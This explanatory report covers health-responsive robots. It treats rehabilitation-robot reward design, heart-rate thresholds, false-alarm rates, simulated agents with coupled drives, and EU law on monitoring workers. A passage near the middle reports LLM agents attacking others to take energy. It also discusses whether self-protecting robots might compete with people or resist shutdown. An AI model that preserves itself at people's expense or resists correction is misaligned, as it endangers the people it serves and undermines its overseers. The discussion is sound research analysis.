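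Training an untested robot on patients could have hurt them, so 33 practitioners acted as patients. Almost all were physiotherapists or occupational therapists, with about ten years' experience on average. Each received a description of a patient's strength and range of movement, and of whether the robot's demands were too low, too high or right. A researcher controlled the robot while the practitioners exercised and answered as they thought such a patient would. They completed 63 sessions and 5,187 repetitions.

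The robot asked for six repetitions per set both when that was supposed to be the right amount and when it was supposed to be too much, so the clinicians were acting the difference in fatigue. The recordings show how experienced clinicians expect an overworked patient to behave. That is useful for a first model, but it doesn't show how a patient's body responds to more work.

Bettosi and colleagues used the recordings to build simulated patients with three levels of tolerance and six patterns of performance, such as a good day or a gradual decline. In each set, a simulated patient can manage a certain number of repetitions. Exertion is 3 if the robot asks for exactly that number and reaches 10 if it asks for at least five more.

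Before rescaling, the reward for a set with exertion between 3 and 8 is

0.8 × (repetitions done / repetitions manageable)² + 0.2 × (1 − (exertion − 3)² / 3).

Exertion therefore counts only as a penalty. If a patient can manage ten repetitions but the robot asks for eight, the reward is at most 0.71. If the robot asks for too many and the patient does ten with an exertion of 5, the reward is about 0.73. The reward is thus slightly higher for overworking this patient than for leaving two repetitions undone.

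After about 5,500 simulated sessions, the trained policy scored an average of 13.8 out of 18. It assigned more exercise to patients with high tolerance and less when patients struggled. But it started each session without information about the patient's condition that day, so on bad days it assigned too much until the third set. Over those sessions, it assigned patients with average tolerance 0.92 more repetitions per set than they could manage, and their exertion averaged 4.66. On good days, it was slow to assign more to patients with low tolerance.

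Bettosi and colleagues propose a short assessment at the start of each session, which would address the early overwork. A designer could also use action masking to rule out any increase after a high exertion score. The system currently has a shared reward but no limit on exertion, and the policy has been used only with simulated patients.

### Why the same heart rate can mean different things

Medicines can make heart rate a misleading measure of effort in the patients who most need monitoring. Beta-blockers slow the heart, and doctors often prescribe them early in cardiac rehabilitation, as *Effect of β-blockade on measures and reproducibility of heart rate, oxygen uptake* (2025) notes. Someone taking them can work very hard without reaching an ordinary heart-rate limit.

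The Karvonen formula can account for beta-blockers, but only if the patient's resting and maximum heart rates are up to date. Suppose the drugs lower a patient's resting rate from 70 to 55 beats per minute and their maximum from 160 to 120. At 60% effort, the threshold should fall from 124 to 94. If staff update the resting rate but keep the old maximum, the formula gives 118. The robot would then not call anyone until the patient was almost at their true maximum.

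A limit set at a fixed percentage of the person's maximum heart rate can also be too high. *Pattern of the Heart Rate Performance Curve in Subjects with Beta-Blocker Treatment and Healthy Controls* (2021) examined a common upper limit of 85% during cycling tests. This limit was too high for 93% of the men and 86% of the women taking beta-blockers, and for 79% of the men and 56% of the women who weren't taking them.

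*Reliability of Resting Heart Rate-based Target Heart Rate for Exercise Prescription* (2025) studied men who had recently had a heart attack and found that a good exercise target was their resting rate plus 25, whether or not they took beta-blockers. The method was unsuitable for patients with a resting rate of 91 or more, because it could lead them to exercise too hard. The wheelchair's fixed rule, by contrast, would slow these patients down even while they were calm, but a user on beta-blockers might be exhausted before it slowed them at all.

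Reported effort can fill some of these gaps, but it needs its own threshold. *Exercise Prescription Guidelines for Cardiovascular Disease Patients in the Absence of a Baseline Stress Test* (2020) recommends a Borg rating of 12 to 16 during exercise, so a rating of 14 is within that range but too high in Bogotá. Patients on beta-blockers also tend to give higher ratings for the same work.

How a robot combines the two signals matters as much as the thresholds. Requiring both to be high reduces false alarms, but it would have missed the man who rated his effort at 7. The Bogotá robot avoids that mistake because a critical heart rate is enough by itself. But if a patient on beta-blockers reports severe effort at a normal heart rate, the robot only asks them to confirm the rating, though they can still press an emergency button on the tablet. A safer rule would call staff if the patient confirmed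 the rating.

In Bogotá, equipment malfunctions produced many false calls in some sessions, and the heart-rate sensor sometimes disconnected, which could have hidden a real emergency. Some patients can't use the sensors. A related trial, *Long-Term Social Human-Robot Interaction for Neurorehabilitation* (Céspedes, Raigoso and colleagues, 2021), excluded people with pacemakers because of possible interference.

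A clinic can also monitor patients without a robot. *Subject-Specific Cardiovascular Signatures Revealed by Arterial Pulse Signals in Patients with Heart Diseases* (2026) describes a US rehabilitation programme that sends each patient's heart signal wirelessly to staff throughout exercise and records Borg ratings. The Bogotá unit had no such system, so its robot probably added more than it would in the US programme.

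### False alarms and graded responses

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if deterioration is rare. Suppose a patient deteriorates in 1 session out of 200, and a detector catches 90% of these cases but also raises an alarm in 5% of normal sessions. In 20,000 sessions, it would catch 90 of the 100 cases of deterioration and raise 995 false alarms in the other 19,900 sessions. Only about 8% of its alarms (90 of 1,085) would be real.

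The Bogotá clinic treats around 200 people a day, so at these rates its staff would face about ten false alarms and one real case a day. If the patients were sicker and 1 session in 20 involved deterioration, about 49% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

Changing the heart-rate threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below uses the figures from the example, and the other rows use invented rates for a lower and a higher threshold.

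| Threshold | Cases caught out of 100 | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 3,980 | 2% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 995 | 8% |
| High | 60 | 40 | about 100 | 38% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches eight more patients but adds 2,985 false alarms, about 373 for each extra patient. If each false alarm only makes the robot ask a five-second question, those 373 alarms add about half an hour of questions. If each one ends a session with ten minutes left, patients lose about 62 hours of exercise in total.

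A robot could therefore use a different threshold for each response, asking a question at the low one, slowing the exercise at the middle one, and stopping it and calling for help at the high one. The right order depends on the setting, since slowing a treadmill is usually harmless but slowing a wheelchair on a road may not be. Stopping abruptly isn't always best. After his heart rate became critical, the man in Bogotá kept walking at low intensity to bring it down gradually.

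A mild response can also help identify the cause. Suppose slowing the treadmill for two minutes brings the heart rate down after 80% of the false alarms at the middle threshold, but after only 10% of the real ones. If the robot calls staff only when the rate stays high, the 1,085 alarms lead to 280 calls, of which 81, or 29%, are real. Staff get far fewer unnecessary calls, but nine more patients go undetected and the other 81 wait two minutes longer for help. The robot should therefore call staff immediately if the reading is very high or the patient says they feel faint.

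## Simulated agents whose own drives depend on a partner's condition

The Bogotá robot called for help because its designers had written a rule about heart rate. Some researchers want machines that would respond without such a rule, because a partner's poor condition would count as a problem with the machine's own condition. They have tested this idea only in simulations, without human participants. In these simulations, a software agent has a body with needs and earns reward by meeting them, and the designer can add a partner's needs to the agent's own.

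### Reward as a return to a healthy state

Living bodies keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within a range they can survive, a process called homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined this idea with reinforcement learning to explain how animals learn. Each quantity has a set point, its ideal value, and the animal's drive, D, measures how far its body is from all its set points. The reward for an action is the reduction in drive:

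reward = D before the action − D after it.

Food is therefore worth more to a hungrier animal, and eating past the set point gives a negative reward. Agents can also learn to act before a need arises. In one simulation, an agent learned to start warming itself when a cue signalled a dose of alcohol that would lower its temperature.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximising this reward also minimises the body's total deviation from its set points, provided that later rewards and deviations count for less. Suppose an agent with a drive of 2 can remove it at once, or let it rise to 5 and remove it all one step later. Without this discounting, both plans earn 2, since the second earns −3 and then 5. If a reward one step later counts for 90% as much, the second plan earns 1.5 and the agent chooses the first. But the proof covers the total over time, so it doesn't limit how far the body may deviate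 at any one moment.

### One agent with food and one without

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) based a simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, controls the food. At each step it either eats or passes food to its partner, which cannot get food on its own. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

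The drive is −ln P, where P expresses how desirable a state is. P is 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low, so the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. In the coupled versions, the possessor's total drive is its own drive plus 0.5 times its partner's. Yoshida and Man trained the possessor 20 times in each of four conditions.

| Condition | Sees partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | Result |
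|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food, short runs |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food, short runs |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, long runs |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food mostly when the partner was low, long runs |

Agents helped when their own drives were coupled to the partner's state, but not when they only saw it. When both agents are low, the coupled agent holding the food eats first, because eating reduces its drive by 2.94 and passing the food reduces it by only 1.47. Once full, it passes food to a low partner, because this still reduces its drive by 1.47, against an average loss of 0.29 from the 10% chance that it becomes low itself.

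A full possessor that can't see its partner and looks one step ahead does better to pass food whenever the chance that its partner is low exceeds about 11%. For a partner that has just eaten, the chance first exceeds that threshold after two steps without food, when it reaches 19%. This fits the behaviour of the affective agents, which kept their partners alive by supplying more food than the partners needed.

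### Why a shared ending did not produce sharing

Uncoupled agents did not learn to prolong their runs, even though a run ended for both agents if the partner starved, which seems to give even an uncoupled possessor a reason to share. If the possessor never passed food, a run would last about 10 steps when the partner started low and about 20 when it started high, out of a possible 2,000.

Possessors probably didn't share food because they lost no reward when the partner starved and the run ended. A possessor that eats at every step keeps its energy high, so its drive stays at 0.05 and its reward is zero. Any further steps would also have earned it zero. Passing food would lengthen the run but expose the possessor to hunger. A penalty for an early ending, or a point for every step survived, might have changed its behaviour, but Yoshida and Man didn't test either.

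A robot and a person can therefore fail together without the robot having any incentive to prevent it. The arm at the gearbox station does have some incentive to prevent a worker's collapse, which would leave the remaining parts unfinished, but only as long as it needs the worker to finish them.

Coupling supplies the missing incentive by changing the reward. Reward is the fall in drive, so a coupled agent's reward is the fall in its own drive plus half the fall in its partner's. In human-robot teams, this would be called a partly shared reward with a fixed weight on the partner's condition.

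### Carrying food to a partner

Yoshida and Man also tested agents that could move. Food was at one end of a five-position corridor and the partner was stuck at the other, so the possessor had to fetch food and carry it across. Energy varied continuously around a set point of 0, and the drive was the square of the energy level. Each step used 0.003 units of energy, and a meal restored 0.1.

Squaring the drive changes who eats first. If the possessor's energy is −0.2 and its partner's is −0.6, a meal would lower the possessor's drive by 0.03 and the partner's by 0.11. The possessor counts half of its partner's reduction, or 0.055, so it gains more by giving the food away, if we ignore the walk. It would eat first only if its own shortfall were more than about half its partner's.

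In the last test, both agents roamed a field looking for food. Either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Coupled agents learned to rescue each other, but uncoupled agents did not, even though each might later need rescuing itself.

### A simpler agent and a test of the mechanism

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the experiment with an agent that plans by fixed rules instead of learning. The agent scores each plan by its own predicted state. Its distress is its own energy shortfall plus λ times its partner's, where λ is the coupling strength. The partner's death doesn't end the run, which removes the shared ending as a possible influence.

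In a one-step version, the agent has an energy of 0.55 and its partner 0.20. The agent eats the food if λ is below about 0.91 and passes it to its partner if λ is higher. Eating leaves the agent at 0.79 and its partner at 0.19, while passing leaves them at 0.54 and 0.44, so the agent ends up with 0.25 less energy when it helps.

In a longer version, the agent had to carry food along a corridor. With coupling, it handed the food over at the ninth of 18 steps. The partner finished with an energy of 0.27, compared with 0.02 without coupling, while the helper finished with 0.605, compared with 0.745. Sanyal counted any rise above the partner's starting energy as a rescue, so a rescued partner could still be far from healthy.

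Sanyal then altered the agent to find out what caused the helping. A sham change, which left the coupling intact, made no difference. The helping stopped when Sanyal switched off the coupling or fed the agent an incorrect reading of its partner's energy. The planner and available actions stayed the same throughout, so the helping depended on an accurate signal of the partner's energy affecting the agent's own distress.

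The figure of 0.91 applies only to that starting state. In the corridor, the agent helped at every tested coupling from 0.25 to 1, as long as living and moving used little energy. Under medium and heavy loads, it did not help at any coupling up to 1. In Yoshida and Man's first game, a possessor looking one step ahead would feed a low partner at any coupling above 0.1 if it was full, but only above 1 if it was hungry. Designers therefore can't assume that a coupling strength that protects a partner in one system will do so in another.

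Sanyal argues that this mechanism differs from a bonus for the partner's welfare because the partner's state acts through the agent's own regulation. This distinction matters for understanding the mechanism but matters less for safety, because in both designs the designer chooses a number that sets how much the partner's distress counts relative to everything else.

### Vulnerable bodies as a route to care

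These experiments draw on a larger proposal in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, where Man and Damasio (2019) suggested building robots that regulate their own condition as living things do. The Science News article *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* gives the example of a robot with soft, sensor-filled skin that could detect a cut and start a repair. Man and Damasio expect such a robot to develop something equivalent to feelings, and propose linking those feelings to other people's.

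In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable reports Damasio's argument that a machine must not only recognise distress but also plan as though harm to others were happening to itself. Yoshida and Man's results fit this view, since their agents ignored a visible need that didn't affect their reward.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that care can grow out of an agent's own vulnerability. An agent that can die has to keep its future options open. Other agents can give it more options by sharing resources and information, so it benefits from keeping them healthy. Over time, it may come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself.

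The field experiment is some evidence against this stronger claim, because its agents were vulnerable and could have depended on each other, but they helped only once Yoshida and Man added the coupling. The test isn't decisive, because its agents were rewarded for a fall in drive, whereas Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind agents that maximise their control over the future. They also describe a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its freedom to increase a pet's, without explicit reward for doing so. But that happened when the agent's model of the world included the pet's states, which may be another form of coupling.

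### A weighted drive offers no guarantee

Like the weights in the search mission, coupling gives the partner's health a finite value, which a large enough need of the robot's own can outweigh. Under the squared drive, a robot at −0.4 would recharge itself before helping a person at −0.6. With a larger coupling, the robot's need would have to be greater before it recharged first, but this could still happen.

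Sanyal's heavier loads expose another weakness. The coupled agent had no fallback, so when it didn't help, nothing called for someone who could.

Supporters can reply that rules fail too, because nobody can write one for every situation. Jonas Kaplan, a psychologist quoted by Crable, points out that a flexible system will also be able to do harm that its designers didn't anticipate. This is a good reason to want a robot whose reward registers harm in general, but it doesn't justify leaving out known limits, such as a systolic pressure of 80 mmHg. A robot with a coupled drive could choose among the actions that a safety filter permits.

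### A needy robot may compete with the person

Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, warn that a robot capable of distress would in effect have a survival instinct. It might then act against the sources of its distress, which could include the people it is supposed to help. They also question whether it is right to build a machine that can feel pain. *Artificial consciousness* reports a call for a moratorium on research into conscious machines until 2050, because such machines might suffer.

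Some evidence of competition comes from language models. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed pairs of agents in a simulated world with 20 units of energy each and no food. They didn't tell the agents to survive, but explained that the agents could share energy or attack to take it. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and it shared energy in 83%. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%.

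These were models from 2024 and 2025, and the percentages suggest only about six trials of each. None had a coupled drive, so the experiment doesn't test the proposal directly. It does show that agents can respond to the same scarcity in opposite ways. In another test, GPT-4o always fetched a treasure when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when the route crossed lethal poison. A robot that protected itself this way might abandon a person in a burning building.

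Man and Damasio argue that a self-protecting robot would be safe if it also had empathy, and summarise their rules for robots as "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that such a robot might resist being switched off. But they argue that a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shares our priorities. They offer no experiment on shutdown to support this.

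A designer might avoid the competition by rewarding the robot only for improvements in the person's condition. A robot vacuum already returns to its charger without suffering from a low battery. Neither coupling study included an agent whose drive depended on its partner alone, so neither shows that a robot must have needs of its own to help. *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* (2025) reports seven survey responses from members of the public who favoured robots that understand people's feelings but have none themselves.

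### Inferred distress can be wrong

In the main experiments, the simulation gave the coupled agent its partner's exact energy. A robot would have to infer a person's condition, and Yoshida and Man tested a version of this problem. A fixed formula turned each agent's energy into five numbers that served as its facial expression. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then inferred its partner's energy from its partner's expression in the same way.

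In the corridor, coupled pairs using this method survived an average of 2,147 to 2,812 steps, depending on what the possessor could observe. Agents that only read their partner's expression survived about 350 steps, close to the 333 that an unfed partner would last if it started at the set point.

The method needs a robot whose body works like its partner's, since both agents used the same formula to produce expressions. Here the robot's own needs are useful because it learns from them what an expression means. Christov-Moore and colleagues likewise expect shared vulnerability to help people and machines understand each other. But a low battery doesn't make a robot pale or breathless, so it would learn little about a patient's states from its own. Designers could train it on human data instead, in which case its own vulnerability would again be of little use.

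A mistaken reading affects training as well as individual decisions. If the robot is rewarded when inferred distress falls, it earns the reward whenever the signs of distress disappear. A patient who faints stops grimacing, and a robot that infers pain from facial expressions would count that as an improvement.

A robot can make errors and still help. Even with an untrained, random decoder, coupled pairs in the corridor survived for an average of 1,125 to 1,628 steps, which Yoshida and Man hadn't expected. In the food game, a possessor could also make up for its uncertainty by feeding its partner too often, because unneeded food did little harm. Such caution would do more harm in a hospital. A tilt table set not to raise anyone with more than an 11% chance of an orthostatic reaction would have left a typical patient in the Copenhagen trial flat in bed.

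## A worker's health data, consent and liability under European law

European law regulates several parts of a robot that responds to its partner's health, but no single law covers the whole system. An invented case shows how the laws fit together. Marta, who has a heart condition, works with three colleagues and a collaborative robot at the gearbox station. Her wristband estimates physical strain, and the robot arm slows whenever the estimate passes a threshold. The team then finishes fewer housings, and all four workers lose part of their bonus.

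Marta needs to know who can see her readings and who chose the threshold. She may want to refuse the band or override the slowdown. If the band misses a collapse, she or her family will want to know who is liable.

Some of the relevant rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act through Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed several duties and changed how the Act treats machinery. The Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

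| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | May 2018 |
| AI Act: ban on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: duties for high-risk systems used in employment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: duties for high-risk AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
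| New AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

### Heart readings and consent

The GDPR prohibits using data about a person's health unless an exception in Article 9 applies. Marta's heart rate is health data. The log of the arm's speed probably is too, because the EU's Court of Justice has extended this protection to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. Anyone who knows why the arm slows could pick out Marta's bad days from the log.

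One exception is explicit consent, which must be freely given, and that is difficult when an employer is asking. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advises that employers can't rely on employees' consent for most uses of data at work. Market Business News reports that the UK regulator takes a similar view, but accepts that consent can be valid for a truly optional programme if nobody suffers for declining or withdrawing. Marta's choice is hardly free if refusing the band means losing her place at the station.

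Two other exceptions are more promising. An employer may use health data to meet its obligations under employment law, if legislation or a collective agreement authorises this and provides safeguards. Health professionals bound by secrecy may use such data for occupational medicine, including assessing fitness for a job. An occupational physician could therefore receive Marta's readings and tell the employer only that she needs a slower pace at this station. Both exceptions require the monitoring to be necessary, so the employer would have to consider whether an extra break or a slower arm for everyone would protect her equally well.

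Article 22 of the GDPR may also apply if payroll software automatically turns each slowdown into a lower bonus. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and allows such decisions to use health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. Losing a few euros once might not be significant, but losing several hundred a month could be.

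### Fatigue, stress and the ban on inferring emotions

The AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025), which don't bind the courts, interpret this ban as covering inferences from biometric data. The Commission counts heartbeats, brain activity and the way someone walks as biometric data under the Act, even if the data can't identify the person.

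Fatigue and pain are physical states under the Act, so the ban does not cover software that detects a driver's fatigue to prevent accidents. It also does not cover software that identifies whether someone is sick. The same wristband can therefore be lawful when its software estimates that Marta is tired but unlawful when it infers that she is anxious or bored.

The European Commission rejects general monitoring of stress at work, even on health or safety grounds, and says that a system to detect burnout or depression would remain prohibited. An employer may measure stress or poor concentration if either creates a specific danger, such as when someone works with dangerous machines or chemicals, but can't then use the data for anything else, including assessing performance.

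This exception is hard to apply to collaborative robots. The better an arm's design prevents injury, the weaker the case that a stressed worker is in specific danger. An employer would find it difficult to justify a system like *PRO-MIND*, which slows a sorting robot when a worker's heartbeat and gestures suggest stress, if the only aim was to make the pace more comfortable. The duct factory's scheduler estimates only physical fatigue, so the ban would not apply to it. A supplier should not be able to avoid the ban by renaming a stress score "fatigue", since heart rate can rise with fear as well as effort.

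Where the exception applies, the Commission expects monitoring to be strictly necessary and limited in time, scale and the people it covers. The employer should check for less intrusive alternatives, and might obtain a written expert opinion in advance. The employer must judge necessity by the danger to health, not its own business needs.

The AI Act may not cover Marta's wristband, because it excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as "slow the arm when heart rate passes 110". The GDPR still applies. A scheduler that learns is more likely to bring extra duties, because the Act classes AI as high-risk if it allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal characteristics. Software that withholds heavy jobs from tired people probably falls into this category. From December 2027, employers will have to tell workers before using such a system and assign competent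 people to oversee it.

### Machinery and medical devices

The Machinery Directive requires designers to minimise the operator's fatigue and stress, allow for differences in strength and stamina, and avoid letting the machine determine the pace of work. A robot that sets Marta's pace to maximise the team's output is hard to reconcile with these principles. The new Regulation keeps them. According to OSHwiki, the EU safety agency's online encyclopedia, it also extends its ergonomic requirements to machines that change their own behaviour or work with varying autonomy.

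According to the European Parliament, the Regulation also requires an independent body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. A program that kept learning Marta's fatigue rates and slowed the arm to protect her could need this assessment. The legal duties depend largely on the supplier's stated purpose. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that, under the amended AI Act, features that only assist users or improve performance don't automatically bring high-risk duties if their failure poses no danger. A supplier might therefore market the slowdown as a comfort feature even if an employer relied on it to protect a worker's heart.

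The July amendment also removed AI in machinery from most of the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full until then. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* contrasts the Machinery Regulation's focus on health and safety with the AI Act's broader focus on human rights. If the new requirements keep the narrower focus, they could protect Marta from a fall but do less about a biased fatigue estimate that loses her work. The AI Act's employment category may fill part of this gap, because it depends on how employers use a system, while the amendment exempts systems classed as high-risk because they are in machinery.

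The wristband or the robot's software becomes a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or preventing disease. A band sold to detect dangerous heart rhythms therefore qualifies, while one sold to estimate exertion does not. The same test applies to software that adjusts a robot's pace to prevent heart attacks. Negotiators considered giving medical devices the same exemption as machinery but decided against it, according to Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement*, so a band or software sold for a medical purpose would have to meet both medical device law and the AI Act's own requirements.

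Manufacturers therefore have a reason to avoid medical claims. But the Commission interprets therapeutic use, one of the permitted medical reasons for inferring emotions at work, to mean the use of certified medical devices. An employer who buys the cheaper industrial band may not qualify for that exception, and will have no evidence that the band can detect a failing heart.

### What the robot safety standard measures

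The 2025 edition of the robot safety standard limits how hard a robot may press or hit someone when the application allows contact. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that there are separate limits for clamping, where a body part can't move away, and for a push that the person can escape. They cap both pressure, which matters most for edges and small surfaces, and force, which matters most for broad or padded ones. In September 2026 the EU recognised the standard under the Machinery Directive, so a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

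The contact limits come from experiments on pain and are in an annex that ISO (2025) labels informative, meaning that it provides guidance. For *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) tested 112 people at 28 points on the body. In the clamping tests, a machine pressed gradually harder until the person signalled slight pain. In the impact tests, a pendulum struck the person at increasing speed.

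Behrens and his co-authors proposed a force limit for each point on the body at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, so about three quarters of people would feel at least slight pain before the force reached the limit. They assumed a workforce that was 70% male. For a blunt object clamping the abdomen, they proposed 60 newtons, but their fitted curves imply that about 73% of men and 93% of women would already feel pain at that force. Earlier findings suggest that bruising or swelling takes about three times the force that first causes pain, so the limits can still prevent injury.

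Marta might not have qualified for these experiments. Behrens and colleagues excluded people whose medical conditions could cause complications or bias the results. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) tested 40 healthy men in their twenties and excluded anyone with high blood pressure, an irregular heartbeat or ischaemic heart disease. The men were well fed and rested when tested, and the researchers had recommended at least six hours' sleep the night before.

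Even perfect contact limits would not protect Marta's heart from the pace of work, and the limit for her shoulder does not change when she has not slept. Salamina, Ferraro and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Human Robot Collaboration* that technical standards did not adjust a robot's operation to the operator's changing condition. In a project with Italy's public insurer for work injuries, they plan to monitor fatigue and slow or stop the robot when fatigue is extreme.

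If Marta's wristband became part of the robot's safety functions, it would have to be far more reliable than people expect a fitness tracker to be. For the function that limits a robot to reduced speed, the standard's default performance level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or a less than 0.2% chance of one over a working year of 2,000 hours. A lost signal need not be dangerous if the arm then slows or stops, but a display frozen on a normal heart rate is much worse because the arm carries on at full speed.

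### Refusing the band and overriding the limit

Whether Marta can refuse to wear the band depends on the employer's legal grounds. If the employer relies on consent, she can withdraw it at any time, but consent is the ground least likely to be valid. If the band is a necessary safety measure, she may have to wear it. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work requires workers to use protective equipment correctly and forbids them to disconnect safety devices arbitrarily.

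There are good reasons to let the worker override a slowdown. She has better information about her symptoms and medicines than the software has, and she may accept some risk to keep a job she values. But she could collapse while a colleague is relying on her to hold a housing, and she may not notice that her condition is getting worse. The bonus also distorts her choice, because her colleagues lose money whenever she accepts the robot's help.

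Marta should be able to use the override to slow or stop the arm at any time without giving a reason, but to restore its speed only within a range that she and an occupational physician have agreed on. They could review the range when her treatment changes.

Her colleagues should help decide the rules for that range. The Commission says that employers introducing this kind of new technology must consult workers or their representatives, in line with national procedures, and that the AI Act doesn't exempt them from this duty. Member states and collective agreements may also give workers stronger protection than the Act. In Germany, works councils have a right of co-determination over technical devices that can monitor employees.

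Even with worker participation, three healthy colleagues who share a bonus with Marta could outvote her in favour of a higher threshold. Workers' representatives could instead negotiate who sees the data, what happens to pay and how a worker can challenge a reading. Marta and her physician could then set her own limit.

### A bonus that rewards hiding symptoms

Suppose the team normally finishes 120 housings in an eight-hour shift, and the employer pays €4 for each one above 100. The four workers share €80, or €20 each. If the arm runs 40% slower for two and a half hours, the team finishes 105 housings and each worker's bonus falls to €5. A 12.5% drop in output therefore cuts the bonus by 75%, and over 20 such shifts each worker would lose €300.

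Marta can prevent the loss by taking off the band before heavy work or by not mentioning her chest pain. Her colleagues may encourage her to do so, since together they lose €45 each shift. The bonus is the same kind of shared reward that designers give robots, and it has the same flaw. The software still enforces the limit, but the workers now have a reason to get around it.

The employer could credit the team with the 15 housings it lost to the limit. Everyone would again receive €20, which would cost the employer €60 per shift. To avoid revealing Marta's condition, the payroll system could show only the total number of housings lost to the limit, late deliveries and machine faults. An employer might object that workers would exaggerate their strain to get an easier pace at full pay. If slowdowns became unusually frequent, the physician could investigate without giving the readings to a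 manager.

Protecting the bonus removes only one reason to hide symptoms. Marta may still fear that too many slowdowns will cost her the job.

### Adaptation and exclusion

A manager who sees that the station is slow may move Marta to a worse-paid job or decline to renew her contract. The EU's Employment Equality Directive prohibits disability discrimination. In *HK Danmark* (2013), the Court of Justice held that an illness can count as a disability if it causes a long-term limitation that hinders someone's full participation in working life. Whether Marta's heart condition qualifies depends on how it affects her work.

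If she does, her employer must make reasonable adjustments, which could include slowing the arm, unless they would impose a disproportionate burden. The Court accepted in the same case that shorter working hours could be an adjustment, so an adjustment isn't unreasonable merely because it reduces output. A bonus formula that treats everyone alike could also be indirect discrimination if it systematically pays less to people whose health makes the arm slow down, unless the employer can justify it.

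Adaptation can exclude someone gradually too. If a scheduler never assigns Marta heavy tasks, she may lose the experience she needs for promotion. The employer should check how the limit affects each person's tasks and pay over several months, ideally through the physician or a workers' representative. Some work may remain unsafe for her even at a slower pace. The law doesn't require an employer to keep someone in a job if they can't do its essential tasks even with adjustments, but the employer should examine the adjustments first.

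### Who answers for a missed collapse

If Marta collapses and the arm keeps moving, the answer depends on what failed.

| Failure | Who might be liable |
|---|---|
| The band froze on a normal reading | The band's manufacturer |
| The arm ignored a correct signal | The robot's manufacturer or the company that installed the system |
| The threshold was too high for Marta | The employer, and possibly the physician |
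| A supervisor switched off the slowdown | The employer |

The employer has a duty to protect her health in all four cases, and under the 1989 directive, hiring an outside expert doesn't release it from that duty. National law determines what compensation she receives. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance pays without proof that the employer was at fault, and generally replaces a claim against the employer unless the employer caused the injury intentionally. The insurer might still dispute whether a collapse was caused by the work or by her existing illness.

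Marta could also claim against a manufacturer. For products already on the market, the 1985 Product Liability Directive requires her to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which would be hard without access to the software. The new directive expressly treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts must presume a defect if a company doesn't comply, or if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. The manufacturer can't escape liability by having her sign a waiver, but a court may reduce her compensation if her own fault, such as a reckless override, contributed to the injury.

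The band was legally defective if it was less safe than people were entitled to expect. Nobody can expect an exertion tracker to detect every heart attack, so a missed collapse doesn't prove a defect. But if the employer told Marta that the band would look after her heart, the employer created that expectation. She may have worked harder because of it, much as clinicians in Bogotá may have prescribed harder exercise once a robot was monitoring their patients.

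### Keeping the readings from managers

The band could process Marta's readings itself and send the arm only one of three instructions: normal speed, slow or stop. Managers would have no heart data to consult when deciding on promotions, which is safer than relying on their promise not to look at it. The GDPR would still apply because the employer chose to monitor her.

Marta's colleagues would still see the arm's speed, and if it slows only when she is at the station, they will soon guess why. The employer could make slowdowns less revealing by letting every worker request one, or by scheduling slower periods for the whole team. Team averages offer little privacy, since in a group of four the one person with a heart condition may account for most of any change in the average.

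Deleting the readings would protect Marta's privacy but could destroy evidence she would need after a collapse. The band could instead keep the readings for a fixed period in an encrypted record that only she or her physician could open. The physician could also report the number of false alarms and missed warnings across the site, so that the employer could check the system without seeing anyone's heart rate.

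### Evidence that workplace wearables prevent injuries

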